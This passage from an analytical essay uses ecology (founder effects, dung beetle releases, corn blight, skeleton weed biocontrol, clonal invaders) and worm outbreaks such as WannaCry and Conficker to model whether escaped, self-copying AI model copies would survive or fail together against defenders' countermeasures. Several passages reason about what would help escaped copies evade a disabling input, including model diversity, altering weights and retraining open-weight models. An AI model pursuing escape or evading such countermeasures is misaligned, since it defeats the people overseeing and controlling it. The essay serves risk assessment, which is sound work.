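As *N* grows, Kish's number approaches 1/ρ. With a correlation of 0.1, a thousand copies count as 9.9 and a million count as almost 10. The limit can be much lower in tests of AI models. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* reports on 14 code-writing systems that each attempted the same 99 problems five times. The median correlation between two attempts at one problem was 0.744. At that correlation, the attempts at each problem count as at most 1.34 independent ones, however often a developer repeats the runs.

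For the question whether at least one founder survives, the effective number is the *n* that gives the right *E* when it replaces *N* in the independent formula with the mean *p*:

n = log(1 − E)/log(1 − m)

For a thousand copies with a mean *p* of 1%, the beta model gives these values:

| Correlation (ρ) | Effective number for averages (Kish) | Effective number for at least one survivor |
| --- | --- | --- |
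| 0.001 | 500 | 692 |
| 0.01 | 91 | 238 |
| 0.1 | 9.9 | 43 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 7.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The second number also has no upper limit in the beta model. At ρ = 0.1, it is 43 for a thousand copies and about 105 for a million, while Kish's number barely changes.

An analyst who measured the correlation, calculated Kish's number and put it into the founder formula would get a 9.5% chance of establishment at ρ = 0.1. In the beta model the correct figure is 35%, so this shortcut would understate the risk by nearly a factor of four. In the all-or-nothing model the correct figure is 9.2%, so the shortcut happens to be close. The second effective number in that model is 9.6, slightly below Kish's. Kish's formula uses only the correlation, but the chance of at least one survivor depends on how much of the probability lies at or very near *p* = 0.

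### Dung beetles in Australia

Ecologists have tested the beta formula on real introductions. Between 1969 and 1984 CSIRO, Australia's national research organisation, released dung beetles across the country to break down cattle dung in pastures. It imported 43 species, mainly from South Africa, and bred them in the laboratory before release. The records show the size of each release and whether the beetles were still there at the last visit, on average a little over four years later.

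In *How propagule size and environmental suitability jointly determine establishment success*, Duncan (2016) compared two of the species. He fitted the formula with a single *p* and with a beta-distributed *p*, as well as models that also accounted for climate.

*Onthophagus gazella* established in 223 of 293 places (76%). The releases ranged from 53 to 7,380 beetles, but small ones did about as well as large ones. The formula with a single *p* fitted the data much worse than assuming a 76% chance everywhere, and the beta formula fitted no better than that assumption. The beta formula's best-fitting distribution had two peaks, so each beetle's chance of establishing was either very high or very low in most places.

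Temperature explained most of the difference. All 37 releases failed where the wettest three months of the year averaged below 15°C, and all 172 succeeded where those months averaged above 25°C. Someone given one successful release and one failed one could pick out the successful one 96% of the time from temperature alone, but only 55% of the time from release size, barely better than chance. This is close to the all-or-nothing model, since a place was either hopeless or so suitable that fifty beetles were enough.

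Even large releases often failed at intermediate temperatures, and allowing *p* to vary still improved the fit after Duncan had included temperature. He suggests that some other condition, unknown or random, also affected the outcome in those places.

*Onitis alexis* established in 46 of 98 places (47%), and for this species release size did matter. Releases ranged from 60 to 2,000 beetles. The estimated mean *p* was 0.19%, with little variation between places. With *p* fixed at 0.19%, the independent formula gives 60 beetles an 11% chance of establishing and 2,000 beetles a 98% chance. The formula with a single *p* fitted the data as well as the beta formula. Even so, given one successful and one failed release, release size and rainfall together would identify the successful one only about 73% of the time, so much of the variation in outcomes remained unexplained.

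Duncan chose these species because they illustrate the contrast, so they don't show how common either pattern is. Every release of *Onthophagus gazella* had at least 53 beetles, but size might well have made a difference among releases of two or five. *Propagule pressure helps overcome adverse environmental conditions during population establishment* reports a similar result for climate in a laboratory experiment with fruit flies, where temperature had the largest effect on whether populations established.

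The beetles' shared fate came from their release site, not their genes, so releasing the next batch elsewhere gave it a new chance of good conditions. Moving AI copies to other machines does not help in the same way, because a weakness in the model's weights goes with them. The dung beetle data support the mathematics of a shared *p*, but they do not show how strongly identical genes, or identical weights, make founders succeed or fail together.

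### New draws of p

Splitting founders into groups raises the chance that at least one establishes, if each group draws its own *p* independently. In the beta example with a mean of 1% and ρ = 0.1, that chance is 35% for a thousand founders that all share one *p*. If they arrive as ten independent groups of a hundred, the chance is 21% for each group and 90% overall.

Groups that arrive at the same site in different years may also get different values of *p*, because conditions there change. Haccou, in *Implications of environmental fluctuations for establishment probability*, found that successive invasions succeed more often than simultaneous ones when the environment fluctuates. A new arrival's line is most likely to die out in its first few generations, so its survival depends heavily on conditions during that time.

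When conditions change slowly, a bad year tends to follow a bad year, so successive arrivals are less independent. Haccou and Serra, in *Establishment versus population growth in spatiotemporally varying environments*, describe earlier models in which such persistence lowered the chance of at least one success in a limited series of attempts. In their own model, crop genes repeatedly enter a wild plant population at two locations. Persistence lowered the chance of establishment when conditions at the two locations rose and fell together, but raised it when they varied separately. This may be because a long good spell at one location gives a new line time to grow while the other location is going through a bad one.

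Haccou and Serra also note that if invasion attempts continue forever and each has a non-zero chance, one will eventually succeed. In such cases they use the *hazard rate*, the chance of success in each generation given that none has succeeded before. The non-zero condition matters for AI copies because repeated releases of the same weights will all fail if defenders already know how to exploit a fatal weakness in them. Without such a weakness, a later release might face a different *p*, since waiting a year may change how alert the defenders are.

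### Repeated attempts by one AI model

Researchers who test AI models use the same mathematics when they let a model try a problem many times. Each attempt corresponds to a founder, and the problem corresponds to the site. If *p* is the model's chance of solving a problem in one attempt, the chance that *k* attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k. A test contains many problems, each with its own *p*, so the failure rate for the whole test is the average of (1 − p)^k over its problems.

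On any single problem in such tests, the chance that every attempt fails should fall exponentially, meaning that each extra attempt cuts it by the same proportion. But earlier researchers had found that average failure over a whole test fell much more slowly, roughly as a power of the number of attempts. To explain this difference, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, checked 128 mathematics problems that the Pythia family of language models had attempted. They found that failure did fall exponentially on each problem and as a power law on average.

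This happens because hard problems make up a growing share of those still unsolved. Suppose three problems have a *p* of 50%, 5% and 0.5%. After ten attempts, the model has almost certainly solved the first, but has a 60% chance of having failed the second and a 95% chance of having failed the third. After a hundred attempts, only the third still adds much to the average failure rate. When a test has many problems of every difficulty, there are always harder ones left, so the average never settles into the fast decline of any single problem.

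Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026) give a short derivation in *More Bang for the Buck*. Suppose that the density of problems near *p* = 0 is proportional to p^(α − 1), as in the beta distribution. After *k* attempts, the problems still unsolved are mostly those with *p* below about 1/k. The share of such problems is proportional to k^(−α), and so is the average failure rate. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, average failure falls as a power of the number of attempts only if the distribution has this shape near zero.

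The lowest values of *p* therefore determine what very many attempts or founders can achieve. If *p* is never below a positive minimum, the average chance of failure eventually falls exponentially. If *p* can be arbitrarily close to zero in the way just described, the average chance of failure falls as a power law in the number of attempts or founders. If *p* is exactly zero for some problems, the average chance of success stays below 100% by a fixed amount, however many attempts or founders there are.

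In *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws*, Levi (2024) fitted a beta formula to published results from several language models on coding and mathematics problems. The exponent, which corresponds to α, was typically about 0.35. With that exponent, ten times as many attempts cut the average failure rate by only 55%. Levi also multiplied the formula by a factor for the highest success rate a model can reach, since a model may be unable to solve some problems. This factor plays the same role as 1 − *c* in the all-or-nothing model.

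Levi then tried a second explanation, in which the attempts are correlated and each adds less than the last. The *i*-th attempt counts as i^(−κ) of an independent attempt, where κ (kappa) sets how fast the value declines. With κ at 0.5, a hundred attempts count as about 19. This version also described the language models' results well, so a curve of successes against attempts is poor evidence about why the extra attempts help so little.

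The beta distribution is convenient but doesn't always fit. Schaeffer and colleagues needed an extra parameter for the highest *p* in the test, because even on the easiest problems the models' chance of success on a single attempt was often at most 1% or 10%. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a scaled version of the beta formula for the same purpose. Nobody has comparable data on the survival of AI copies, so using a beta distribution for them is an assumption, and a different distribution would change the figures in the tables above.

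Meir and colleagues prove that the best policy with a fixed number of attempts is to move to a new problem after every failure and return only after trying all the others. Attempts at the same problem share a *p*, so a failure suggests that the problem is hard. In their tests on coding, mathematics and reasoning problems, this policy solved more problems in the same number of attempts than persisting with each one until it was solved. The dung beetle programme could have applied the same rule after a failed release at a cold site by trying a different site before sending more beetles to the first.

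The values of *p* that matter most are also the hardest to measure. If a model fails a problem in all of ten thousand attempts, its *p* might be one in a hundred thousand or exactly zero. Schaeffer and colleagues get around this by counting how many problems fall below the limit of measurement and fitting a curve to the rest, so their estimates below that limit depend on the curve's assumed shape. Similarly, a trial in which a thousand AI copies all died out could show that *p* was probably below about 0.3% under those conditions, but not whether ten million copies would do any better.

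## Evidence from genetically uniform crops, weeds and invaders

Duncan's dung beetles succeeded or failed together because they shared a release site, not because they shared genes. Genetically uniform crops, and weeds and animals that clone themselves, are a better guide to what shared genes do. If identical genes make individuals succeed or fail together, such populations should collapse whenever something exploits a weakness they all have. Some have collapsed, but others have spread across several continents.

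### The corn blight of 1970

Seed companies produce hybrid corn by crossing two parent lines. Corn plants have both male and female flowers, so the companies used to pay workers to pull the male flowers off the mother plants to prevent self-fertilisation. In the 1950s and 1960s the companies switched to mother plants with *Texas male-sterile cytoplasm*, which make no working pollen. Cytoplasm is the part of a cell outside the nucleus. It contains mitochondria, which supply energy, have a few genes of their own and pass from mother to offspring. By 1970 more than three-quarters of American corn had this cytoplasm, so most hybrids had the same mitochondria even though their nuclear genes differed.

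Southern corn leaf blight, a fungal disease, was already common in warm, humid regions before 1970. The most widespread strain of the fungus, race O, infects corn with any cytoplasm, according to *Odyssey of environmental and microbial interventions in maize crop improvement*. In 1970 a different strain, race T, swept through the United States. *Comparative Genome Structure, Secondary Metabolite, and Effector Coding Capacity across Cochliobolus Pathogens* lists the target of race T's toxin as a single protein, URF13, in corn with Texas cytoplasm. The same protein makes the plants male-sterile, which is the trait seed companies wanted, so they spread susceptibility to race T along with it.

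*Genetic basis of resistance to southern corn leaf blight* puts the loss at 20–30% of the national yield, or about $1 billion. The percentage is probably too high, since average yield per acre fell by about 16% between 1969 and 1970. Either way, most of the crop survived, although most of it was susceptible. The fungus needs warm, wet weather, so it ruined many fields in the South but did much less damage in cooler or drier places.

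In 1961, breeders in the Philippines reported that corn with Texas cytoplasm was unusually prone to the blight. American tests found nothing wrong with it, probably because race T, the strain that could exploit this weakness, was absent or rare in the United States. The plants were as vulnerable in 1965 as during the 1970 epidemic, but they had not yet been exposed to that strain.

Seed companies controlled the disease by going back to normal cytoplasm. South African breeders did the same after an outbreak in 1974, according to *Recent advances in the population biology and management*, a review of corn diseases in Africa. Otherwise different plants had failed together because they shared one component, and changing that component protected them without replacing the rest of their genes. AI copies with different memories and instructions are in a similar position if the weights they share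 contain a flaw.

### What mixing varieties achieves

The blight showed that uniform crops can fail together, but not how much difference variety would have made. Zhu, Chen and colleagues measured this for rice blast, another fungal disease, in *Genetic diversity and disease control in rice* (2000). Farmers in China's Yunnan province planted rows of a valuable but susceptible rice between rows of resistant hybrids. The susceptible rice had 94% less severe blast and yielded 89% more than when grown alone. Blast on the hybrids fell by about half. By the end of the two-year trial, the farmers had stopped spraying for blast.

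The susceptible plants had the same genes in both kinds of field, but they were safer in the mixture because most spores from an infected plant landed on neighbours they could not infect. Mixing protects against threats that spread from one individual to the next, but not against frost, which reaches every plant separately. Similarly, running among different models would not protect an AI copy from defenders who send a disabling input directly to each machine, though it might help if the countermeasure had to spread from copy to copy.

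*Does genetic diversity protect host populations from parasites?* (Gibson and Nguyen, 2020) combined the results of 102 studies of parasites, including disease-causing microbes. The studies measured how many hosts the parasite infected, how heavily it infected them or how many it killed.

| Type of study | Number of studies | Parasitism in diverse populations, compared with uniform ones |
| --- | --- | --- |
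| Experiments on crops | 55 | 51% lower |
| Experiments on other hosts | 24 | 18% lower |
| Surveys of wild populations | 22 | No consistent difference |

The crop figure is a weighted average over 235 experiments, and a weighted average over the 55 studies gives 42%. For other hosts the margin of error runs from 1% to 31%, so the benefit could be very small. Gibson and Nguyen had expected crops to benefit more. Breeders often rely on a single gene to resist a disease, and they know which varieties have it, so they can choose a mixture that will work. A diverse group of bees or water fleas may happen to contain no resistance to the parasite.

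In the wild, low diversity can lead to heavy parasitism, but heavy parasitism can also increase diversity, because a parasite that attacks the most common lineage makes that lineage rarer. Threatened species were an exception. Their less diverse populations tended to have more parasites, with a correlation of −0.54 between diversity and parasitism. Gibson and Nguyen added that comparison after registering their study plan, and the contrast with other species weakened when they used a looser definition of "threatened".

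The effect also varied widely between experiments, and nobody has explained why. Ekroth, Rafaluk-Mohr and King, in *Host genetic diversity limits parasite success* (2019), found a similar average benefit in 23 studies of hosts other than crops. In their data, diversity helped in the field but not in the laboratory, and against microbes but not against larger parasites such as worms. Gibson and Nguyen tested 11 possible explanations, including experimental setting and parasite type, on a larger set of experiments, and none accounted for the variation.

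### Averages and extremes

Correlation between individuals' survival changes how much the number of survivors varies but not the average number, so an average cannot show whether individuals tend to survive or die together. For parasites, the corresponding question is whether infection varies more among genetically uniform populations than among diverse ones.

In *Conventional Wisdom Revised in Terms of a Diversity‐Uncertainty Model*, Paplauskas (2026) tested this by re-analysing 211 comparisons from 48 studies of animals and bacteria. The prediction depends on how varied the parasites are. If all the hosts are alike and all the parasites are alike, the parasites should infect either nearly every host or hardly any. If the parasites are varied, some will match the uniform hosts, and infection should be high almost everywhere.

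Across all the comparisons, host diversity lowered the average level of infection but had no clear effect on its variability. Results for parasites that live on only one host species were closer to the prediction. Infection was about 40% less variable among diverse hosts than among uniform ones when those parasites were uniform, but about 80% more variable when they were varied. Neither result is statistically significant alone, but the difference between them is.

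In these data, the nearest biological equivalent of AI copies is hosts that reproduce only asexually. Among them, diversity cut the variability of infection by about half, with an uncertainty range of 19% to 72%. Its effect on average infection was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. A shared cause would produce this pattern, but the evidence for the pattern is thin. Mode of reproduction was the only one of eight further factors that clearly affected variability, and testing that many makes a chance finding more likely. Paplauskas also notes that nearly all the comparisons with uniform parasites came from laboratories, while most of those with varied parasites came from the field, so the effects of parasite diversity and study setting are hard to separate.

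On average, diversity clearly reduced infection only by parasites that live on a single host species. For parasites with several host species, the estimated benefit was smaller and could have been zero. Such parasites can already infect different hosts, so diversity offers less protection against them. The corn blight fits this pattern, since the uniform plants were vulnerable to a strain whose toxin acted on one protein.

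### Biological control of weeds

Most of these parasites met their hosts by accident or in an experiment, whereas people hunting for AI copies would search for a countermeasure that works. Biological control of weeds is a closer comparison. Researchers search a weed's native region for an insect, mite or fungus that attacks it, check that it doesn't attack other plants, and release it where the weed has invaded.

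If genetic uniformity makes a population easier to attack, weeds that reproduce asexually should be easier to control. Burdon and Marshall (1981), in *Biological control and the reproductive mode of weeds*, compared 81 attempts at biological control and found that asexual weeds were effectively controlled significantly more often than sexual ones. They concluded that people choosing which weeds to target should consider the weeds' genetic structure.

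Chaboudez and Sheppard re-examined the question in the mid-1990s and found that the success of biological control did not depend on how a weed reproduces. According to *Choosing the target weed*, they objected that the 1981 sample did not represent weeds in general and that the conclusion drawn from it rested only on a correlation. McFadyen (1998) wrote in *Biological Control of Weeds* that further analysis had disproved the supposed difficulty of controlling sexual weeds.

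Researchers have since reopened the question with larger data sets. *Plant traits predict the success of weed biocontrol* (Paynter and colleagues, 2012) covered programmes against 80 weed species and found that three traits together predicted the results well: how the weed reproduces, whether it lives in water or wetland, and whether it is also a major weed in its native region. Control was highly effective against asexual water plants that are not major weeds in their native region.

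Panta, Schwarzländer and colleagues (2024), in *Traits of insect herbivores and target weeds*, analysed 881 releases in which the insects or mites had established. In 199 of them (23%), the damage was so heavy that the weed needed no other control. Heavy impact was most common against weeds that spread only vegetatively, such as by runners or fragments, while little or no effect was most common against weeds that spread only by seed.

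These results match what Burdon and Marshall expected, but they don't show that genetic uniformity is the reason. Many plants that spread by fragments live in water, where control also tends to work better. Water hyacinth accounts for 118 of the 243 releases against water and riverside weeds, so one species can skew the comparison. Panta and colleagues also grouped seeds that form without fertilisation with sexual seeds, although plants grown from unfertilised seeds may be as uniform as those grown from fragments. A fairer test would put these clonal seeds in their own group. Their data also leave out fungi, which are often so specialised that they attack only one strain of a weed.

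### Skeleton weed in Australia

Skeleton weed, a relative of the dandelion, makes seeds without fertilisation, so all the descendants of one plant form a clone. Three genetically distinct types, A, B and C, reached Australia, and A became the most common. By the 1950s many people considered skeleton weed the country's worst weed. In dry seasons it could cut crop yields by 80%, and ploughing multiplied it because each piece of root could grow into a new plant.

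In 1966 researchers went to southern Europe to look for natural enemies of skeleton weed. CSIRO's *Biological control of skeleton weed* describes how they found a rust fungus that kept the weed there at a tenth to a hundredth of its Australian density. The first strains they collected did not infect form A, but one they later found at Vieste in Italy did. They released it in Australia in 1971, followed by a mite and a midge. The rust spread quickly across the south-east, and form A declined over the next nine or ten years. *Chloroplast DNA analysis of the invasive weed, Himalayan balsam* reports a decline of up to 99% in places.

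The strain from Vieste did not infect forms B and C, which spread through most of the area that form A had occupied. Researchers had found an effective enemy for form A within five years. CSIRO spent another twenty-five years looking for strains that would attack the other two forms, and made its last release in 1996, but none of the later introductions succeeded.

Burdon, Groves and Cullen (1982), in *The impact of biological control on the distribution and abundance*, documented the change between 1968 and 1980 and tested whether the rust could have caused it. They grew forms A and C together, with and without the rust. The two forms competed equally without it. When the researchers regularly infected form A, its dry weight fell substantially and that of form C rose by at least 10%. The rust therefore helped form C, which it could not infect, by weakening its competitor.

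Forms B and C have never caused as much trouble as form A did, and CSIRO suggests they may be less competitive. The experiment casts some doubt on that explanation, at least for form C, although plants grown side by side in a trial may behave differently from plants in a wheat field.

Against this strain of rust, Australia's millions of skeleton weed plants gave the weed closer to three chances to persist, one for each form. Plants of form A grew on farms hundreds of kilometres apart, but distance protected them only until the spores arrived. Plants of different forms could have entirely different prospects even in the same field. If several AI models had escaped, a disabling input that worked on only one of them could have a similar effect, leaving more machines free for the others.

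Genetically varied weeds can resist a control measure from the start. Himalayan balsam, which grows from sexually produced seed, has invaded riverbanks across the British Isles. Researchers released two strains of a rust fungus against it in England and Wales, one from India and one from Pakistan, but some populations resist both.

### Clones that spread anyway

Several of the world's most successful invaders are clones. The New Zealand mud snail has colonised Europe and North America with almost entirely female populations that breed without mating, and one clone dominates in the western United States. A handful of clonal lines of Asian *Corbicula* clams have spread through rivers in Europe and the Americas. The marbled crayfish, which German aquarium keepers first noticed in the 1990s, is all female and descends from a single animal. In *Clonal genome evolution and rapid invasive spread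 of the marbled crayfish* (2018), Gutekunst, Andriantsoa and colleagues found almost identical genomes in animals from different countries and estimated that the crayfish's range in Madagascar had grown about a hundredfold in ten years.

The usual explanation is that these clones tolerate a wide range of conditions. Herbert Baker, the botanist behind Baker's law, described a "general-purpose genotype", a set of genes that does reasonably well in many environments without adapting to each. The mud snail, for instance, survives in both fresh and brackish water and over a wide range of temperatures. In the founder formula, such a clone has a high *p* at almost every site. Founders that share a *p* of 90% will usually succeed together, so correlation does them little harm.

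Members of a clone also share strengths. Crayfish plague, a disease that kills most European crayfish, does much less harm to North American species. The marbled crayfish descends from one of those species and has the same resistance, so using the plague as a countermeasure would fail against every marbled crayfish. Identical AI copies would likewise share any resistance to a particular input, so defenders who found that it failed on one copy could expect it to fail on the rest.

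Two reviews often cited as evidence that invaders need little genetic diversity don't show that clones do well, because most of the species they cover reproduce sexually and most of the introduced populations kept much of their diversity. *Founding events in species invasions* (Dlugosch and Parker, 2008) compared introduced populations of 80 species with populations in their native regions. The introduced populations had lost 15–19% of their diversity on average, depending on the measure. *Paradox Lost* (Roman and Darling, 2007) found that fewer than half of the aquatic invaders it reviewed had lost a significant amount. Repeated introductions from different places had often restored diversity that the first founders lacked.

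### Failed introductions and controlled experiments

Biologists study the invasions that succeeded, because an introduction that dies out in its first year seldom leaves a record. Suppose people accidentally introduce a thousand uniform populations and a thousand varied ones, and 2% of the uniform populations and 10% of the varied ones establish. Biologists will later find 20 uniform populations and 100 varied ones. They will know that uniform populations can succeed, but without a count of the failures, they can't tell whether uniform populations fail more often or are just introduced less often.

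Explaining clones' success by their broad tolerance has the same problem. If biologists call a clone a general-purpose genotype because it has invaded many places, the label doesn't help predict which clones will invade. Testing the explanation would require measuring clones' tolerance before they are introduced and then recording the outcome of every introduction. Records of biological control include failed releases of control agents, but they cover only weeds that had already invaded, so they contain no information about clones that failed to invade.

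Experiments avoid this problem because the experimenter sees every failure. They can also separate the number of founders from their genetic variety, which normally rise together. Hufbauer, Rutschmann and colleagues did this with whiteflies, tiny sap-sucking insects, in *Role of propagule pressure in colonization success* (2013). They released smaller or larger groups of inbred or outbred insects onto their usual host plant or an unfamiliar one. Larger groups and outbred groups produced more adults, but only genetic background consistently affected how many offspring each insect left. Inbreeding harmed establishment more in the harsher environment.

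Only part of this result applies to AI copies. Inbred animals often inherit the same harmful gene variant from both parents, which weakens each animal. This lowers *p* but does not by itself make the founders' outcomes more correlated. Copying an AI model doesn't weaken it in this way, since the thousandth copy works as well as the first.

Forsman's 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, *Effects of genotypic and phenotypic variation on establishment are important for conservation, invasion, and infection biology*, also covers other kinds of variety. In both plants and animals, more varied founding groups established more often, and the benefit was greater in the wild than in laboratories or semi-natural enclosures. Experimenters who control temperature, food and disease remove many of the unexpected hazards that variety might protect against.

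Part of the benefit of genetic diversity may come from sampling. Suppose that one genotype in five can live at a site, that a single suitable founder is enough, and that nobody knows in advance which genotypes are suitable. Ten founders of one genotype have a 20% chance of establishing, while ten founders with different genotypes have an 89% chance, because they fail only if all ten are unsuitable. Both groups have an average of two suitable founders, but in the uniform group either all ten are suitable or none are.

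This calculation assumes that the single genotype is a random draw. If someone has already tested the genotypes and picks one that suits the site, the uniform group always establishes, and adding other genotypes only dilutes it. Escaped copies of an AI model would fall between these two cases. Developers select models for doing many tasks well, and a model that had copied itself out would have shown that it can handle at least some hosts. But nobody would have selected it for surviving countermeasures that defenders had not yet invented.

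### A matching enemy, its arrival and time

Uniformity harms a population most when an enemy can exploit a trait that all its members share. Race T did this to maize with Texas cytoplasm, and the rust from Vieste did it to form A. The first rust strains that the Australian researchers collected could not, and form A's uniformity protected it against them. Defenders against an escaped AI model have one advantage over plant researchers. If they can obtain the model's weights, they can try inputs on their own copy until one works, whereas the researchers had to search from Spain to Iran for a fungus that already existed.

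An enemy also has to reach a clone to harm it, and some invasive clones may owe their success to leaving their parasites behind. In New Zealand the mud snail's enemies include parasitic flatworms that sterilize it, but most of its populations abroad have escaped them. Even decades of success in such a population doesn't show whether the clone could withstand its old enemies. Likewise, a population of AI copies may have lasted for months because no defender has yet tried the right input, or because that input cannot reach machines that accept no messages.

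Uniform populations usually become more vulnerable over time, because parasites evolve to infect whatever is common. Dybdahl and Lively's *Host-parasite coevolution* (1998) tracked clones of the mud snail in a New Zealand lake. Parasites there infected recently common clones more easily than rare ones, which suggests that parasites adapt to a successful clone after a delay. A single survey could fall within that delay and find the clone healthy.

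A uniform countermeasure can also become less effective over time. In the 1990s, researchers in New Zealand released a wasp that reproduces asexually to control the Argentine stem weevil, a pasture pest that reproduces sexually. It worked well for several years, until the weevils became more resistant. *Asymmetry in reproduction strategies drives evolution of resistance in biological control systems* uses a mathematical model to show why such control can fail, and finds that lasting success requires much more genetic variation in the control agent than in the pest. AI copies that reproduce without error would have no variation, while defenders could keep changing their methods. If the copies began to alter their weights or harness, the advantage could shift to them.

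McFadyen writes that successful biological control never eradicates the target weed and usually takes ten years or more. One reason the weed survives is that even a well-matched enemy lives on it, so the enemy becomes scarce as the weed does and misses scattered plants. A disabling input does not die out when its targets become rare, so defenders could keep looking for copies and sending it until it had stopped every copy that would accept it.

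## Evidence from identical software under attack

An input that disables an escaped AI model will wipe out the whole population only if defenders can deliver it to every copy before any copy changes. Attacks on computer programs test this better than plant diseases do, because copies of a program are exact and an attack can reach thousands of them in a day. Even cloned plants pick up mutations, and a fungus can take years to cross a continent. People have attacked identical programs for decades, and records of those attacks show how many copies failed together and which ones survived.

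### The monoculture argument

By one market estimate, Windows made up 94% of the operating systems sold to American consumers in 2002. Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues argued in *CyberInsecurity* (2003) that this uniformity made the world's computers as vulnerable as a field planted with a single crop. They cited Nimda and Slammer, two *worms* (programs that copy themselves from computer to computer) that had spread quickly because nearly every machine they attacked had the same flaws.

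Geer and colleagues distinguished random faults from attacks that spread. Spare computers protect a company against a broken disk, because two disks seldom break on the same day, but not against a worm that exploits a flaw in all of the computers. To guard against such a worm, the company needs more than one kind of computer or operating system.

This debate is about worms attacking identical computers. If AI copies escaped, they would be the identical targets and people would be the attackers. The uniformity that worries network administrators would therefore help people hunt the copies.

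Critics replied that variety makes systems more expensive to run and harder to protect. In Geer and Aucsmith's exchange *Monoculture* (2003), Aucsmith pointed out that an airline buys only a few types of aircraft because they are cheaper to run and maintain, even though more types would reduce the chance that one design defect grounds its fleet. Mike Gunderloy, in ADTmag's *Questioning the Monoculture Argument*, added that a company's few security specialists would protect eight kinds of web server less well than one.

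Gunderloy also doubted that a program would fail just because it was common. Apache ran more websites than Microsoft's web server but had not suffered comparable worms. An attack needs an exploitable flaw and somebody willing to look for it. Freedom to Tinker's *Monoculture* (2004) accepts that popular products attract more attackers, and calls the extra risk a "monoculture penalty". Each new user of a popular product raises this penalty for all the others, and escaped AI copies might face a similar penalty as their population grows.

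Gunderloy's best objection was that a software company can repair its product during an attack, while a farmer can't repair a potato. For AI copies, this difference favours the defenders. Microsoft sends its customers a repair when a worm exploits a flaw in Windows, but escaped copies would have no supplier to do this for them.

Bruce Schneier, who co-wrote *CyberInsecurity* with six others, returned to its argument in 2010 in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*. He still considered monocultures dangerous but thought the comparison with potatoes too simple. The Storm worm had infected between 1 and 10 million of more than a billion possible victims, or at most 1%. Two computers with the same operating system may have different firewalls, antivirus programs and settings, and one may have updates that the other lacks. The low infection rate makes these differences look more protective than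 they were, because Storm spread mainly through emails that people had to open, and most people didn't open them.

Schneier also argued that two operating systems are little better than one, and that a network with both is open to attacks on either. Whether this is a drawback depends on what counts as failure. Suppose each system independently has a 30% chance of being disabled by a worm in a given year. A company with one system has a 30% chance of losing everything. A company with both has a 51% chance of losing something but only a 9% chance of losing everything. The company may well prefer one system, but a population that can regrow from a single survivor is better off with two.

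### The same job with different code

Stamp's *Risks of Monoculture* discusses whether programs that do the same job must also share their flaws. In August 2003 the Blaster worm infected more than 1.4 million Windows machines in less than a month. It exploited a *buffer overflow*, a flaw that lets an overlong message spill into memory that the program uses for something else. Ordinary copies of a program all have this flaw in the same place, so one attack works on every copy.

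Stamp imagines a company that instead sells versions with the same functions but substantially different code. Each version might still contain the overflow, but an attacker would probably have to write a separate attack for each, because such attacks depend on how a program arranges its memory. This variety doesn't protect against attacks on rules that all the programs have to follow, such as a flood of half-finished connection requests, which can tie up any computer that opens connections in the standard way.

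The protection is even weaker if the attacker only wants to stop the program, because an overflow attack that fails to take control often makes the program crash. Blaster could spread only from machines that kept working, but a crash would be enough for defenders against escaped AI copies.

A disabling input would also work differently from an overflow attack, because it would depend on how the model responds, not on how its code is arranged. The units of a neural network can be reordered so that the list of weights changes but every output stays the same. The reordered network would be a different file with the same weakness. A model without the weakness would have to respond differently to the input, so it would not be equivalent to the original.

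### WannaCry

WannaCry was a worm that encrypted a computer's files and demanded $300 in Bitcoin to restore them. It started spreading on 12 May 2017 through a flaw that Microsoft had patched two months earlier. Mackenzie reports in *WannaCry Aftershock*, a study for the security company Sophos, that it reached more than 200,000 computers in 150 countries, including many in Britain's National Health Service.

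In MalwareTech's *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (2017), the security researcher Marcus Hutchins described how he stopped WannaCry. On the afternoon of the attack, he obtained a copy, noticed that it tried to contact a web domain nobody owned, and registered the domain himself. He had registered several thousand such domains in the previous year, mostly to count infected machines, and did not expect this one to do anything else.

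Every copy of WannaCry tried to contact the domain before it did any damage. If the domain answered, the copy shut down; otherwise it encrypted files and looked for other machines. Hutchins confirmed this by running the worm twice on a test machine, once with the domain reachable and once with it blocked. The worm encrypted his test files only when the domain was blocked.

Hutchins thinks WannaCry's developers added the check to recognise researchers' test environments, some of which answer every request, even for domains that don't exist. Another malicious program did this by contacting five random domains. WannaCry contacted the same domain every time, so registering it once was enough to stop copies all over the world. Nobody had to find the infected machines, because each copy contacted the domain itself and stopped when it got a reply.

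The registration came too late for machines whose files WannaCry had already encrypted. It also did not protect machines that could not reach the domain, as Hutchins's second test showed. He warned that the registration would stop only this version of the worm, since anyone could remove the check and release WannaCry again.

New versions appeared within days. On 14 May somebody uploaded one whose check did not work to a site where researchers share malicious files. On 15 May Check Point Research registered the domain that another new version was using, and soon saw about one connection per second (*WannaCry*, 2017). That version kept the check and changed only the address, so the same countermeasure worked again.

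Mackenzie examined the versions of WannaCry still spreading at the end of 2018. In three months, Sophos's software had blocked 5.1 million attempts to install it, involving 12,481 different files. The original file accounted for 40 of those attempts. Mackenzie obtained 2,725 of the files, which together made up 97.8% of the attempts. All of them ran whether or not Hutchins's domain responded, but they did little visible damage because their encryption code was broken. The most common was the version from 14 May 2017.

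Sophos counted attempts to spread, so its figures leave out copies of the original worm that shut down when the domain answered. Jamie Hankins, who registered the domain with Hutchins, said that it had prevented about 60 million encryptions in June 2019 alone. Many copies of the original were apparently still on people's computers two years later, and would have become active again if the domain had gone offline.

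The versions of WannaCry that escaped the countermeasure did so because people had edited them. WannaCry copied itself exactly, so a resistant version could not arise by random mutation. Mackenzie infers from the nature of the changes that people other than WannaCry's creators made them. People could similarly help an open-weight AI model escape a countermeasure by retraining it.

### Conficker

Conficker also spread through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had already patched. Researchers first detected it in November 2008, and in January 2009 a third of Windows machines still lacked the patch. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) followed Conficker for almost six years.

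Every day, each infected machine checked 250 web domains for new instructions, using a formula that all copies shared to generate the list. Security researchers worked out the formula and joined with Microsoft and other companies to register or block the domains before Conficker's authors could use them. Two mistakes in March 2009 let the authors update some of the copies to a version that generated 50,000 domains a day and could also pass updates from machine to machine. The group still mostly succeeded in cutting off the authors, who eventually abandoned the worm.

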